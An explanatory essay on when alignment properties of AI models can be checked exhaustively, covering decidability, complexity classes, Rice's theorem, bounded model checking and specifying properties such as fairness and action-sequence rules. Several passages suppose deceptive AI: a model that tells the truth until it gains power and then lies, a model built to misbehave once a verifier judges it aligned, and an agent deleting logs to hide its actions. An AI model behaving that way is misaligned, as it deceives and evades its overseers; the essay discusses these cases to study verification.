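# When alignment-relevant properties can be checked exhaustively and when they cannot

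## What does it mean to check a model exhaustively?

Checking an AI model exhaustively means determining whether it has a property on every input in a stated set, either by running the model on each input or by giving a proof that covers them all. This is part of formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves things about programs. It matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend, because many alignment claims are universal. For example, "This model never gives out the password" is a claim about every prompt anyone could type, and a test suite contains only some of them. A computer can settle some universal claims completely. Others would take more computation than anyone will ever have, and for some no algorithm exists. Which of these applies depends largely on the limits set in the question, such as how long the inputs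 may be or how many bits the model uses to store a number.

### Language models as functions

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed finite list called the vocabulary. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) defines such a model as a function that takes a string of tokens and returns a probability distribution over the tokens that could come next. Generating longer text means repeatedly picking a token, appending it to the string and applying the function again.

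One can also define a language model as a single probability distribution over all finite strings, as *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory* (2026) does. The probability of a string is the product of its next-token probabilities and the probability of a special end-of-sequence symbol after the last token. In practice, developers build the next-token function because implementing the distribution over strings directly is infeasible. *Lossless Vocabulary Reduction for Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2025) describes the standard arrangement, in which a neural network computes a score for every token at once and the softmax operation turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

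A deployed model has limits that this definition does not require. It can process only a certain number of tokens at once, called its context limit, and its hardware stores each number in a limited number of bits. With a vocabulary of V tokens and a context limit of n tokens, there are V + V² + … + Vⁿ non-empty inputs. This number is finite but grows very fast with n.

Suppose the vocabulary has only two symbols, a and b, and inputs have at most three symbols. Then there are 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 non-empty inputs:

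a, b, aa, ab, ba, bb, aaa, aab, aba, abb, baa, bab, bba, bbb

Suppose that on these inputs the model's score for a is always 3.5 and its score for b is the number of b's in the input. After bbb the scores are 3.5 and 3, which softmax turns into probabilities of about 0.62 for a and 0.38 for b.

### Properties and counterexamples

A safety property has the form "for every x in the domain D, the output f(x) satisfies P". D is the set of inputs the claim covers, and P is a condition each output either meets or fails. In the toy model, let b stand for something the model must not output. D is the list of 14 strings, and P is the condition that a is a more probable next symbol than b. The property holds because b never scores more than 3.

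Even here, someone has to choose a precise statement of P before checking it. Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so b can follow any of the 14 inputs if the system samples its next token. In that case, "the model never outputs b" is false. The same sentence is true if the system always takes the most probable token. The claim that b never has a probability above 0.4 is also true.

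In the lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks*, Bollig (2026) writes a range of useful properties in this form. Some concern pairs of inputs. For a network that grants loans, a fairness property requires the same decision for any two applicants in D who differ only in sensitive features such as gender. Robustness has the same structure, with two inputs that differ by a small amount.

One counterexample is enough to refute a claim about every input. If we lower the toy model's score for a from 3.5 to 2.5, the property fails on bbb, where b now scores higher, and on no other string. Once we find bbb, we know the claim is false without checking the other 13 inputs. For a fairness property, the counterexample would be a pair of applicants. Asking whether the property holds on all of D is therefore the same as asking whether D contains an input on which it fails, with yes and no swapped.

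Theorists mostly study the version about existence, which they call satisfiability. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies it for transformers, the kind of neural network behind current language models. The problem is to decide whether a given transformer T, which accepts or rejects strings, accepts any string at all. Safety properties can be checked this way too. In one of the paper's examples, a network should accept an input only if a value immediately follows every key. To check this, one negates the requirement and asks whether the network accepts any input in which a key is not immediately followed by a value. If the answer is "satisfiable", the network violates the requirement.

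Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the model once, but confirming that none exists requires accounting for every input in the domain.

### Sampling, enumeration and proof

Testing a sample takes the least computation, but it is the weakest approach. If a tester picks five different inputs at random for the faulty toy model, which fails only on bbb, the test misses the fault with probability 9/14, or about 64%. If a fraction p of inputs fail and a tester draws N inputs independently, the chance of finding no failures is (1 − p)ᴺ. When one input in a million fails, a million random tests still find no failures about 37% of the time. A sample with no failures supports the claim that failures are rare under the distribution the tester drew from, but it gives little assurance against an attacker, who does not choose prompts at random.

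Enumeration means running the model on every input in D. For the toy model, this takes 14 runs, after which we know how it behaves on all 14 inputs. A major advantage of this method is that it doesn't require understanding the model's internals, but it only works if D is finite and small enough to test every input.

A proof can cover many inputs without running the model on any of them. A string of at most three symbols contains at most three b's, so b's score is at most 3, which is less than 3.5, and the property holds for every input in D. The proof is short because the scoring rule is simple. It depends on the length limit, because on bbbb the score for b is 4 and the property fails.

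A proof can cover an infinite domain, whose inputs can't all be checked one by one. Bollig gives a small network with two real-number inputs whose output is max(x₁ − x₂, 0) + x₂. By elementary algebra, this equals the larger of x₁ and x₂ for all real numbers. A second network has the same layout but less tidy weights. It returns 3.049 on (3, 2), 9.026 on (4, 9) and 92.79 on (4, 93), so a tester who accepts errors below 0.25 would pass it on all three as computing the maximum. But on (0, 1000) it returns 997.27.

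An exhaustive check accounts for every case in the domain, either by enumerating the cases or by proving a result that covers them all. Even a large sample is not exhaustive unless it includes every case.

### Decidable, sound and complete

A problem is decidable if some algorithm halts with the correct yes-or-no answer on every instance of it. Any single question about a single model is trivially decidable, because either a program that just prints "yes" or one that just prints "no" is correct. Decidability is a meaningful distinction only for infinite families of questions, such as "given any network of this type and any property in this language, does the network have the property?"

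If every domain in the family is finite, the model halts on each input and a program can evaluate P, the problem can be decided by enumerating the inputs. Some problems over infinite domains are also decidable. Bollig proves that a broad class of questions about networks built from weighted sums and the function max(z, 0) is decidable over all real inputs, by translating the network into a decidable logic of linear inequalities. But if the models in the family are as expressive as arbitrary programs, Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can decide any non-trivial question about what they compute.

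A verifier, the tool that does the checking, is sound if it never approves a false claim and complete if it approves every true one. Either property is easy to get alone, since a verifier that approves nothing is sound and one that approves everything is complete. If sampling is used as a verifier that approves a claim whenever no test fails, it will approve every true claim but may well approve a false one too, so it is complete but unsound.

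Many practical verifiers make the opposite trade. For example, a verifier might use the input's length plus one as a crude upper estimate instead of counting the b's in the toy model's input. For inputs of length three, the estimate is 4, which exceeds 3.5, so the verifier does not approve the property even though it is true. Anything it does approve is true, because the estimate is never too low. A "no" from such a verifier therefore means "not proved" rather than "unsafe". Sälzer and colleagues cite four papers from 2019 to 2021 on verifying transformers and note that the methods in all four are incomplete.

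### What a check costs

A decidable problem may still take too long to solve. By convention, a problem is tractable if some algorithm solves it in time that grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the instance, n. When n is 100, an algorithm that takes n² steps needs 10,000, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰. The convention is rough, since an algorithm that takes n⁵⁰ steps counts as tractable but is impractical, and one that takes 2ⁿ steps is still fast when n is 3.

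Complexity theorists sort decidable problems into classes by the resources they require. P is the class that polynomial time suffices for. Four larger classes come up repeatedly in work on verifying models:

| Class | Which problems belong to it | What this implies for running time |
|---|---|---|
| NP | Those where every "yes" has a certificate of polynomial length that a computer can check in polynomial time | Trying all certificates takes exponential time; nobody has a polynomial method for the hardest problems, or a proof that none exists |
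| PSPACE | Those that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes | At most exponential; here too a polynomial method remains a logical possibility |
| NEXPTIME | Those where every "yes" has a certificate of up to exponential length that a computer can check in exponential time | Trying all certificates takes doubly exponential time, on the order of 2 to the power 2ⁿ; the hardest problems provably have no polynomial method |
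| EXPSPACE | Those that a computer can solve with an exponential amount of memory | At most doubly exponential; the hardest problems provably need exponential memory, and therefore at least exponential time |

Each class contains the one before it: P ⊆ NP ⊆ PSPACE ⊆ NEXPTIME ⊆ EXPSPACE. Theorists have proved that NP is strictly smaller than NEXPTIME and PSPACE strictly smaller than EXPSPACE. A problem is hard for a class if a polynomial-time translation turns every problem in the class into it, and complete for the class if it also belongs there. (This sense of "complete" has nothing to do with complete verifiers.)

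If one run of a model takes polynomial time, a bad input can serve as an NP certificate that the model fails on some input of length at most n, provided the input isn't too long relative to the problem statement. In unary, n is written as a row of n marks, so the length limit is as long as the longest input it allows. In binary, a limit of one million takes only 20 digits, so the certificate can be exponentially longer than the problem statement. Sälzer and colleagues show that, for the transformers they study, the bounded question is NP-complete when n is written in unary and NEXPTIME-complete when it is written in binary.

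The standard example of an NP-complete problem is 3-SAT, which asks whether some assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies a logical formula of a certain simple form. Exhaustive search tries all 2ⁿ assignments (Cook, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, 2026). Researchers had long based other results on the exponential-time hypothesis that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2ᶜⁿ for some constant c above zero. In October 2026 OpenAI and then Anthropic published proofs that the hypothesis is false. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the exponent in OpenAI's algorithm as roughly n · log log n / √(log n) (*The Exponential Time Refutation*, Computational Complexity, 2026). This exponent grows more slowly than cn for any constant c above zero, but the running time is still far from polynomial. Fortnow adds that the algorithm offers nothing new for NP problems such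 as the travelling salesman problem.

It does not make checking faster in practice either. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider computed from the paper's own parameters that the algorithm remains an exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, and no computer could store a larger one. Whether P equals NP was still open in late November 2026, when the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson put the chance that they differ at 96% in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). He had lowered his estimate to 95% after the refutation, then raised it after a proof of a related algebraic conjecture.

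All these classes describe the worst case over a family of instances, so a hardness theorem does not show that one particular trained model is hard to check.

### What one can bound

An exhaustive check can limit any of five quantities. The two most obvious are input length and vocabulary size. In the toy model, adding a third symbol, c, raises the number of inputs from 14 to 39, while allowing only a's reduces it to three.

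Output length matters when P concerns more than the next token. If a response consists of three symbols, each of the 14 inputs has eight possible responses, so checking everything the model could output means covering 112 input-response pairs.

For a system that acts repeatedly, such as a controller that steers a vehicle, the natural way to limit the check is by number of steps. Bounded model checking searches for a violation within the system's first k steps. Gross and colleagues apply this to text generation, treating each new token as a step. In their example, with three tokens and two steps, 3 + 9 = 12 strings can arise from the starting text. For real vocabularies, they limit the domain further by keeping only the most probable tokens at each step, up to a chosen number or a chosen share of the probability. They combine the rest into a single end state that the check does not explore.

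Limiting precision, by contrast, changes the model and leaves the set of inputs the same. Fixed-width arithmetic with k bits can represent 2ᵏ different values. As Sälzer and colleagues explain, it must round anything that falls between those values, and on overflow it either stays at the largest value or wraps around. Rounding can make a property fail. If the toy model's 3.5 is stored in a format that holds only whole numbers and rounds down, a and b tie after bbb. Overflow can also make a property hold when it fails in exact arithmetic. If the model keeps its 3.5 intact but counts b's in a two-bit counter that stops at 3, the score for b never passes 3, so a stays ahead on inputs of every length, including bbbb, where the exact version failed.

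## Do undecidability theorems show that alignment cannot be checked?

Undecidability theorems do not show that alignment cannot be checked, although several papers argue that they do. These papers reason that alignment depends on what a program does, and that questions of that kind are undecidable. The theorem behind this argument is correct, but it shows only that no single procedure can answer such a question for every program, and it applies only to programs with unlimited memory.

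### Rice's theorem

By Rice's theorem (1953), for any non-trivial semantic property, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the program has it. A property is semantic if it depends only on what a program outputs on each input, not on how its code is written, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. "Never prints the password" is such a property. "Has fewer than 100 lines" is not semantic, and a computer can decide it by counting.

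The proof starts from the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program M ever stops when it runs on a given input i. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can decide this for every M and i. Suppose one could. Then we could write a program D that reads a program's code, uses the algorithm to check whether that program stops when given its own code, and does the opposite. Given its own code, D would stop if and only if it does not stop, which is a contradiction.

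Now suppose a verifier could decide for every program whether it ever prints the password. Take any M and i, and write a new program with two steps:

1. Run M on i, and discard anything it prints.
2. Print the password.

The new program reaches step 2 only if M stops on i, so the verifier would approve it exactly when M runs forever. That would solve the halting problem, so no such verifier exists. The same proof works for other non-trivial properties if step 2 runs a program chosen so that either it or a program that never outputs anything has the property, but not both.

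### From programs to alignment

Melo, Máximo and colleagues applied the theorem to AI in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024). *Scientific Reports* published a revised version, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025). They set aside the difficulty of stating what people want and assume a judge, a program that takes an input and an output and returns true or false. A model is aligned if the judge approves its output on every input. Alignment is then a non-trivial semantic property, so it is undecidable for arbitrary models. They also describe a model built to defeat any proposed verifier. The model runs a built-in copy of the verifier on its own code and misbehaves on some input if the verdict is "aligned".

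Melo and colleagues stress the word "arbitrary" and do not conclude that aligned systems are impossible. They propose that developers start with a finite set of components already proved aligned and combine them only through operations proved to preserve alignment. This yields infinitely many systems that are all proved aligned. Their main example is a filter that passes a model's output to the judge and replaces anything the judge rejects with a fixed, approved output. The filter works for any model that halts, but they acknowledge that it moves the difficulty into the judge.

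The other half of their remedy is to guarantee that the system halts. A feed-forward network always does, so if its inputs have L bits, it can be checked exhaustively by running all 2ᴸ of them. An agent that calls a language model in a loop may never finish. They suggest adding a step counter that forces the agent into a final state, or giving it a utility function with a penalty that grows with running time. The counter works however the model behaves, but the penalty works only if the system really maximises that utility function, and they set out to check whether a system pursues its intended objective in the first place.

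A guarantee that a program halts does not by itself make its other properties decidable, although Melo and colleagues write that it does. For example, a program could take a number n, run a machine M on input i for n steps, and print the password if M has stopped by then and "ok" otherwise. This program halts on every n, but it is safe on all of them if and only if M never stops on i, which is undecidable in general. The inputs must also be limited, as Melo and colleagues do assume in their 2ᴸ example.

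For a plain prohibition, halting isn't necessary either. If a filter withholds all output until the judge approves it, no forbidden output reaches the user, even if the model runs forever and the user never gets an answer.

### All programs and one program

Rice's theorem does not rule out proving a fact about one particular program. For example, suppose a program can run any other program, but its last step blocks any output containing a certain password. This program can still carry out any computation, and the proof that it never prints the password takes one line.

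*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* makes a stronger version of the argument. It invokes Turing's theorem and Gödel's incompleteness theorems to argue that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave unpredictably. This is true in some respects. For example, no algorithm can predict, for every input, whether the filtered program above will ever answer, but we can still be certain that no answer contains the password.

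Undecidability does imply that, in any formal proof system that proves only true statements, some programs that never print the password have no proof that they are safe in this sense. If all of them had proofs, a computer could decide whether any given program ever prints the password by searching through all possible proofs and, in parallel, through all inputs and running times. One of the searches would always succeed, which is impossible because no algorithm decides this question. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from Gödel's theorem. Neither argument shows that a given model is one of these safe programs without a proof, and a developer who controls the design can aim for a model that has one.

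A tool can be useful on a problem that is undecidable in general. Researchers use C-RASP, a small programming language whose programs count symbols in a string and compare the counts, as a simplified stand-in for transformers. No algorithm can decide for every C-RASP program whether the set of strings it accepts is trivial. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)* (Jiang, Hague and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless presents a verifier for C-RASP. It translates programs into Lustre, a language for embedded systems, and runs an existing model checker on the result, which can prove that a condition holds at every position of every input. One program in the paper recognises balanced brackets by checking that closing brackets never outnumber opening ones and that the totals match at the end. On each benchmark from the literature, synthesis and verification together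 took at most 300 seconds. Because the general problem is undecidable, any sound tool of this kind must fail to settle some C-RASP programs.

### A fixed model is a finite table

The proof of Rice's theorem needs programs that can simulate any other program for as long as it runs, and a transformer by itself cannot do this. Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, describe a deployed transformer as a fixed function on a context window of fixed length. With fixed precision, this function is a finite table, so enumerating its entries decides any computable property of it. The same algorithm works for every such model, given its weights, number format and context limit.

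Because the table is finite, undecidability doesn't rule out checking it in principle, but it is far too large to fill in. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of only 1,000, it has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ rows. Melo and colleagues accept that real computers have finite memory but argue that a useful limit has to keep the number of cases near 2⁸⁰ rather than 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰.

Gumbau Mezquita objects that finiteness doesn't help even in principle. The objection rests on Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can decide whether a logical sentence is true in every finite structure. As the paper says, checking one fixed finite structure is decidable. The problem becomes undecidable when the task is to determine whether a safety statement holds for every possible finite system. A developer checking one model doesn't need to answer that question unless the model can turn into a different system.

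The finite table also bears on an argument that doesn't use computability theory. In *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, a Scientific American opinion essay, the philosopher Arvan (2025) argues that a language model can face "an uncountably large number" of prompts and situations, so tests cover only a tiny part of them. Arvan compares a model that tells the truth with one that tells the truth until it gains power over humanity at midnight on January 1, 2026, and then lies. Both fit all the data from before that date, so on this view no research can tell them apart in time.

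The number of possible prompts is finite for a fixed context window, and countable even without one. More importantly, a fixed model gets the date only from its input. A tester in 2025 could have typed in a prompt that gave the date as January 1, 2026 and described the model as in control. If the model would lie in response to that prompt in 2026, it would already do so in 2025, given the same sampling choices. The honest and treacherous models therefore give different outputs for prompts that a tester can try today.

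Arvan is right that testers will run very few of those rows and may not guess which ones matter. A model with real power over infrastructure might receive inputs that no simulation reproduces. This is a strong objection to testing. Arvan extends it to research on models' internals, arguing that any evidence comes from a small subset of scenarios, but a proof about the weights would cover rows that nobody has run.

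### How unbounded computation comes back

Deployed systems surround the transformer with other software, which can restore the computational power lost to the fixed window. Cui and colleagues treat such a system as a transformer, a rule for picking tokens, and a context manager that determines which text the transformer sees when there is too much to fit in its window. They find that the context manager matters more to the system's computational power than the transformer does. In the table below, the memory column follows their results, and the other two follow from textbook results about machines with that much memory.

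| What the system does with text beyond the window | Memory it can use | Can an algorithm decide whether one given input ever leads to a bad output? | And whether any input of any length does? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces older text with a short summary | Constant | Yes | Yes |
| Keeps the text in a queue, reading from the front and adding each new token at the back | Proportional to the input's length | Yes | No |
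| Reads and writes an external memory of unlimited size | Unlimited | No | No |

A tool that runs arbitrary code has the same effect as the external memory. Cui and colleagues note that a system with such a tool is Turing-complete, meaning it can compute anything a computer program can, regardless of which transformer it contains. Real disks are finite, so the last row is an idealisation, but the number of possible states doubles with each added bit of storage.

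Another route is unlimited chain of thought, the intermediate text a model generates before it answers. Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025) proved in *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* that transformers with ordinary softmax attention can then compute anything computable. Earlier proofs needed an idealised attention that picks out single positions exactly, to track where a simulated Turing machine was reading. The new proof instead simulates a counter machine, which is also Turing-complete but only adds to and subtracts from a few counters and tests whether they are zero. The model writes one token for each step the machine takes. To find a counter's current value, it counts how often each kind of step appears in the text so far and adds up their effects.

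In one example, the machine accepts a string if it has an even number of a's. The model emits a token t, meaning "subtract two", as long as the number of a's minus twice the number of t's is positive. It accepts when the difference reaches zero. On aaaa it emits t twice and accepts. On aaa the difference goes from 3 to 1 to −1, where no rule applies, so the model rejects.

The theorem needs several assumptions:

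- The chain of thought has no length limit, and the model can attend to all of it.
- Attention scores grow with the logarithm of the text's length.
- Some units in the network switch abruptly from 0 to 1, which standard units only approximate.
- For arbitrary inputs, attention also receives specially designed information about relative positions. Without it, the construction cannot recognise palindromes, for example.

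Jiang and colleagues tested models on five arithmetic tasks with numbers written in binary. Models given this position information were trained on inputs of up to 100 symbols and scored 100% on inputs of up to 300. Models without it scored at most 0.4% on the longer inputs. This is evidence that models can learn such procedures, though only at modest lengths.

Cui and colleagues object to calling results like this one Turing-completeness. In the proof, the window grows with the text and internal values have unlimited precision, so in their view it describes a family of ever larger models, not one deployed system. Even with constant precision, the window still has to grow. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (Li and Wang, 2025) shows that constant-precision transformers whose window grows as s(n), where n is the input length and s(n) is at least n, solve exactly the problems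 solvable with memory proportional to s(n).

If the context window were unlimited, undecidability could affect a single model. *Ask, and it shall be given* (2024) constructs one fixed transformer that can compute any computable function if it receives the right prompt, and lists the unbounded window as a limitation. No algorithm could decide for every prompt whether this transformer would eventually print the password. But it is easy to show that the model is unsafe without a filter, because some prompt encodes a program that prints the password.

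A proof about a system may also not hold after the system modifies itself. Gumbau Mezquita represents self-modification as a rule that turns each program into its successor, and uses Rice's theorem to prove that for certain rules no algorithm can decide for every program whether it is safe before the change if and only if it is safe after it. The paper's conclusion that only systems that have stopped changing their behaviour can have lasting certificates is too strong, because the theorem assumes a rule that makes at least one safe program unsafe. If a system may rewrite everything except the filter on its output, one proof continues to cover the prohibition even as the system's behaviour changes.

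### Impossibility results with a time limit

Agarwal (2026), in *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification*, argues that no verifier can be sound, general and tractable at once. "General" means that the verifier approves every aligned system and that its verdict covers the full, unbounded input domain. "Tractable" means that it runs in time polynomial in the size of the model. The paper gives three arguments, each concluding that a verifier with two of these properties must lack the third. The three conclusions are logically equivalent, so one correct argument is enough to establish them all.

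For networks built from weighted sums and max(z, 0), deciding whether some input violates a simple linear condition is NP-complete, so a sound and complete verifier cannot run in polynomial time unless P equals NP. For Turing-complete systems, Rice's theorem rules out such a verifier, however slow.

Agarwal's other two arguments depend on modelling choices. One uses the fact that swapping two neurons, along with their connections, changes a network's internals but not its outputs. It assumes that two networks computing the same function can differ in alignment. But the theorem also assumes that alignment depends only on the function a network computes, and no property can satisfy both assumptions. Part of the evidence for the first assumption comes from game-playing agents that learned to run to the end of a level, where the coin was always placed in training, instead of seeking the coin.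 Such an agent matches a coin-seeking one only on the training levels, so the two compute different functions.

The remaining argument applies to testers who see only a system's outputs. A polynomial-time verifier can query only finitely many inputs, and two systems may differ on the rest. But a verifier that reads the weights can prove things about inputs it never runs. The algebraic proof for Bollig's small network, for example, covers all real numbers.

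Agarwal adds that a bounded domain makes sound and tractable verification possible again. This isn't generally true for networks of variable size, because the NP-completeness result Agarwal cites holds even on bounded domains. But giving up completeness makes fast verifiers possible, and Agarwal allows for this by counting the rejection of some aligned systems as a loss of generality.

Yao (2025) claims in *The Alignment Trap* that verifying the safety of sufficiently expressive systems is coNP-complete. Problems in coNP are those where every "no" answer has a short certificate, such as an input on which the system fails. Yao's proof starts from a logical formula with m true-or-false variables and builds a system that takes values for those variables as input and produces a catastrophic output whenever those values make the formula false. The system is safe exactly when the formula is true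 under all 2ᵐ assignments, and deciding whether it is true under all of them is a well-known coNP-complete problem.

This reduction is also standard, but Yao's broader conclusions depend on further assumptions. One conclusion is that at most 1 in 2^(2^m) of all possible systems is safe. This figure comes from counting only one input-output function as safe and weighting all functions equally, but training doesn't pick functions at random. Programmers routinely write correct sorting programs, even though only a minute share of all functions sort lists correctly.

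The tolerance for error matters more. With m variables, a single bad assignment gives a failure rate of 2⁻ᵐ, so the proof covers only tolerances below that. Yao nevertheless concludes that even a threshold of one failure in a million is out of reach for powerful systems. With 20 or more variables, one in a million is larger than 2⁻ᵐ, so the proof doesn't apply. Three million random tests without a failure would then rule out a failure rate above one in a million with 95% confidence, for inputs drawn from the same distribution. With fewer than 20 variables, there are at most 524,288 inputs, and a computer can try them all.

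The hardness result does apply when the tolerance is zero, and the tolerance must be zero against an attacker who searches for the one bad input. Yao argues that capable AI systems will themselves seek out such edge cases, which would make worst-case guarantees necessary. Even then, a developer may be able to build a system that is easier to check than the worst case.

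## Which alignment-relevant properties can be stated so that a machine can check them?

A machine can check a property once someone has written a test for it that a program can run. Melo and colleagues assumed such a test when they gave their verifier a judge that returns true or false. The judge is easy to write for many rules. It can look for a password in an output, compare the decisions on two loan applications or search a log for a payment that nobody approved. There is no agreed test for honesty, intent or harmfulness, so checks of those properties rely on substitutes.

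Correctness can be just as hard to write down. Bollig's example is a network that labels pictures of animals. It is correct if it calls a dog a dog, but stating mathematically which pictures show dogs is extremely hard, and anyone who could do it probably wouldn't need the network. It is much easier to state that a small change to a picture must not change the label. Checking this requires comparing the labels of two pictures, while searching for a password requires only one output.

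### Properties of a single output

The simplest rules concern only the output, such as "the output never contains the string swordfish" or "the output is valid JSON", a standard format for structured data. A text search can check whether an output contains the string, and a parser can check whether it is valid JSON.

These tests are exact, but only for what they literally state. For example, a search for a password misses an output that spells it backwards or puts hyphens between the letters. The search should also run on text instead of tokens, because a model can produce "swordfish" from the tokens "sword" and "fish" or from "sw" and "ordfish", and a search for one pair misses the other.

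Even a property of one output can be undecidable if the output is a program. For example, by Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for code of every length whether it will ever delete a file. Limiting the length leaves finitely many programs, so a correct table of verdicts exists, but no general method can fill in the table for every limit. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about whether code is secure. A checker can still decide different properties, such as whether the code contains a particular command or whether it deletes a file within its first million steps on a given input.

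### Properties of an input and its output

Some rules forbid an output only after certain inputs, so the checker needs both. One is the requirement that a network accept a string only if a permitted value follows every key. Sälzer and colleagues give another example, based on a spam filter. Let E be a set of suspicious words. We want to know which of them are together enough to guarantee that the filter rejects a message, whatever else the message contains. For a candidate set E′, the property is:

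for every message w, if w contains all the words in E′, the filter rejects w.

A counterexample to a set of words is a message that contains all of them and is not rejected. To show that every word in E′ is needed to guarantee rejection, the checker takes each word in turn and looks for a counterexample to E′ without that word. If E′ has 20 words, this takes 20 further checks, although E′ has about a million subsets. These checks are enough because every smaller subset is contained in at least one of the 20 sets checked, so if the subset guaranteed rejection, that set would too.

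The strictest rules of this kind allow only one right answer for each input, which a reference program computes. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) uses such a rule for prompts with an open quotation, where the task is to choose the matching closing mark. The program chooses by looking up the opening mark, and the check requires part of a neural network to make the same choice on each of 1,280 prompts. The network is about the size of the 2019 language model GPT-2, and Somani modified it to make the check possible.

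The check compares only the scores of the two closing marks, so the network would still pass if it scored a comma higher than both. Somani treats this restriction as part of the claim.

### Properties that compare runs

Some rules can be broken only by two runs together. In lending, for example, a run is one applicant with one decision. If a woman and a man submit otherwise identical loan applications, a bank that approves both or rejects both is fair in the sense that gender makes no difference. A list of runs permitted by this fairness rule would therefore have to include approval and rejection for each applicant. But that list would also permit a bank to approve the man and reject the woman.

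Computer scientists call a condition like this a hyperproperty, a term that Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider introduced. An ordinary property is a set of permitted runs, and a system has the property if each of its runs is in the set. A hyperproperty is a set of permitted sets of runs, so it applies to all of a system's runs together. A filter that checks one run at a time therefore cannot enforce fairness.

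Somani's version of such a rule, called task-relevant invariance, has this form:

∀x, x′ ∈ D: R(x, x′) ⇒ d(x) = d(x′)

Here d(x) is the decision on input x, and R holds for pairs of inputs that differ only in ways that should not affect the decision. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of inputs, but a checker can run each input once, store the decisions and compare them. Somani's 1,280 prompts, for example, form 818,560 pairs but need only 1,280 runs. For an infinite domain, a proof can treat two copies of the network as one larger network with two inputs.

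The result depends heavily on D and R. If D contains only a bank's actual customers, there may be no two who differ only in gender, in which case any decisions satisfy the formula. To avoid this, the checker has to add the missing counterparts to D. If applications include first names and R relates only applications with the same name, a model can discriminate by name and still pass.

A major advantage of comparing runs is that the checker doesn't need to know the right answer. In Arvan's example, a model tells the truth until it gains power on a certain date and then lies. We could ask it the same arithmetic question in two prompts that describe it as in control and differ only in the date. If its answers differ, it has broken the rule that the date must not affect its answer, whichever answer is true. However, a model that always lies in the same way, or gives the same reply to everything,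 would pass. If the system samples its replies at random, even two runs on the same prompt can differ, so the rule must compare the probabilities of replies instead.

### Properties of action sequences

An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions, and many rules for agents concern the order of those actions. One example is "no payment before approval", where each action is approve, pay or other. A finite automaton can express this rule. It has a fixed number of states and moves between them as it reads each action, starting in the state "No approval".

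| Current state | Next state after "approve" | Next state after "pay" | Next state after "other" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | Approved | Violation | No approval |
| Approved | Approved | No approval | Approved |
| Violation | Violation | Violation | Violation |

On the sequence approve, pay, other, pay, the automaton moves to Approved, back to No approval, stays there, and then moves to Violation.

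The English rule fits more than one automaton. In the table, every payment needs a new approval. If one approval should cover all later payments, "pay" must lead from Approved back to Approved, and the sequence above is then allowed. The automaton in the table also ignores a second approval that arrives before the first payment. Counting unused approvals without limit would take infinitely many states, but seven states are enough if there are never more than five unused approvals.

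The automaton reads only labels, so another program has to translate what the agent does into "approve", "pay" or "other". If the agent buys something by clicking a button in a browser and that program labels the click "other", the check passes.

In the technical sense, a safety property is a rule about the sequence of steps in a run where every violation happens at a definite step and nothing afterward can repair it. "No payment before approval" is an example. A liveness property is one that can still be satisfied after any finite sequence of steps. "The agent eventually answers every request" is an example, because an agent that hasn't answered after a million steps could still answer at the next one. Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider proved in 1985 that every property of single runs is a combination of a safety property and a liveness property. Rules for agents usually need both, because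 an agent could satisfy the payment rule by doing nothing.

Bounded model checking suits safety properties because a violation within the first k steps is enough to show that the property fails. A finite number of steps cannot by itself refute a liveness property, such as the property that every request is eventually answered. But liveness is still decidable for a system with finitely many states. Such a system must revisit a state if it leaves a request unanswered forever, so a checker can search for a loop that contains no answer.

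Bollig describes the Büchi automaton, which reads infinite sequences and accepts those on which it can pass through a marked state infinitely often. One example accepts exactly the infinite strings of 0s and 1s that contain infinitely many 1s. An algorithm can decide whether such an automaton accepts at least one sequence, in time proportional to its number of states and transitions.

Adding a deadline is often simpler. Bollig mentions the rule that whenever a variable reaches a critical threshold, it falls back below the threshold in the near future. This is a liveness property if "in the near future" means "eventually", but a safety property if it means "within ten steps", because ten further steps at or above the threshold definitely violate it.

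The same distinction applies to text. Once a response contains the password, later tokens cannot remove it, but unfinished JSON is invalid only until the last bracket is added. Wadhwa and colleagues' verifier, BEAVER, includes an optimisation for tests where later tokens cannot undo a violation.

### Honesty, intent and harmfulness

A statement is honest if the speaker believes it. A checker that compares a model's answers with an encyclopedia tests accuracy rather than honesty, because a model can repeat an error from its training data and believe it. To test honesty, we would need an agreed way to determine what a model believes.

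Intent is similarly hard to state in a form a machine can check, because agents can take the same action for different reasons. One agent may delete a log file to free up disk space and another to hide what it did. Harmfulness depends on the world outside the model, since the same paragraph about drug doses may help a nurse and endanger someone else.

Harmfulness has no complete formal specification, so verifiers use an oracle. Wadhwa and colleagues define an oracle as a deterministic, decidable function that takes a complete response and returns pass or fail. It can be a string match, a static analyser (a program that examines code without running it), a trained classifier or a language model acting as a judge. A judge model qualifies only if it always gives the same verdict on the same response. Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge the lack of a complete specification and that their guarantees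 are relative to the chosen oracle.

With Φ as the oracle, the claim is "for every x in D, Φ(f(x)) = pass". Enumeration can decide this claim if D is finite and the model halts, but the claim is only about what the oracle approves.

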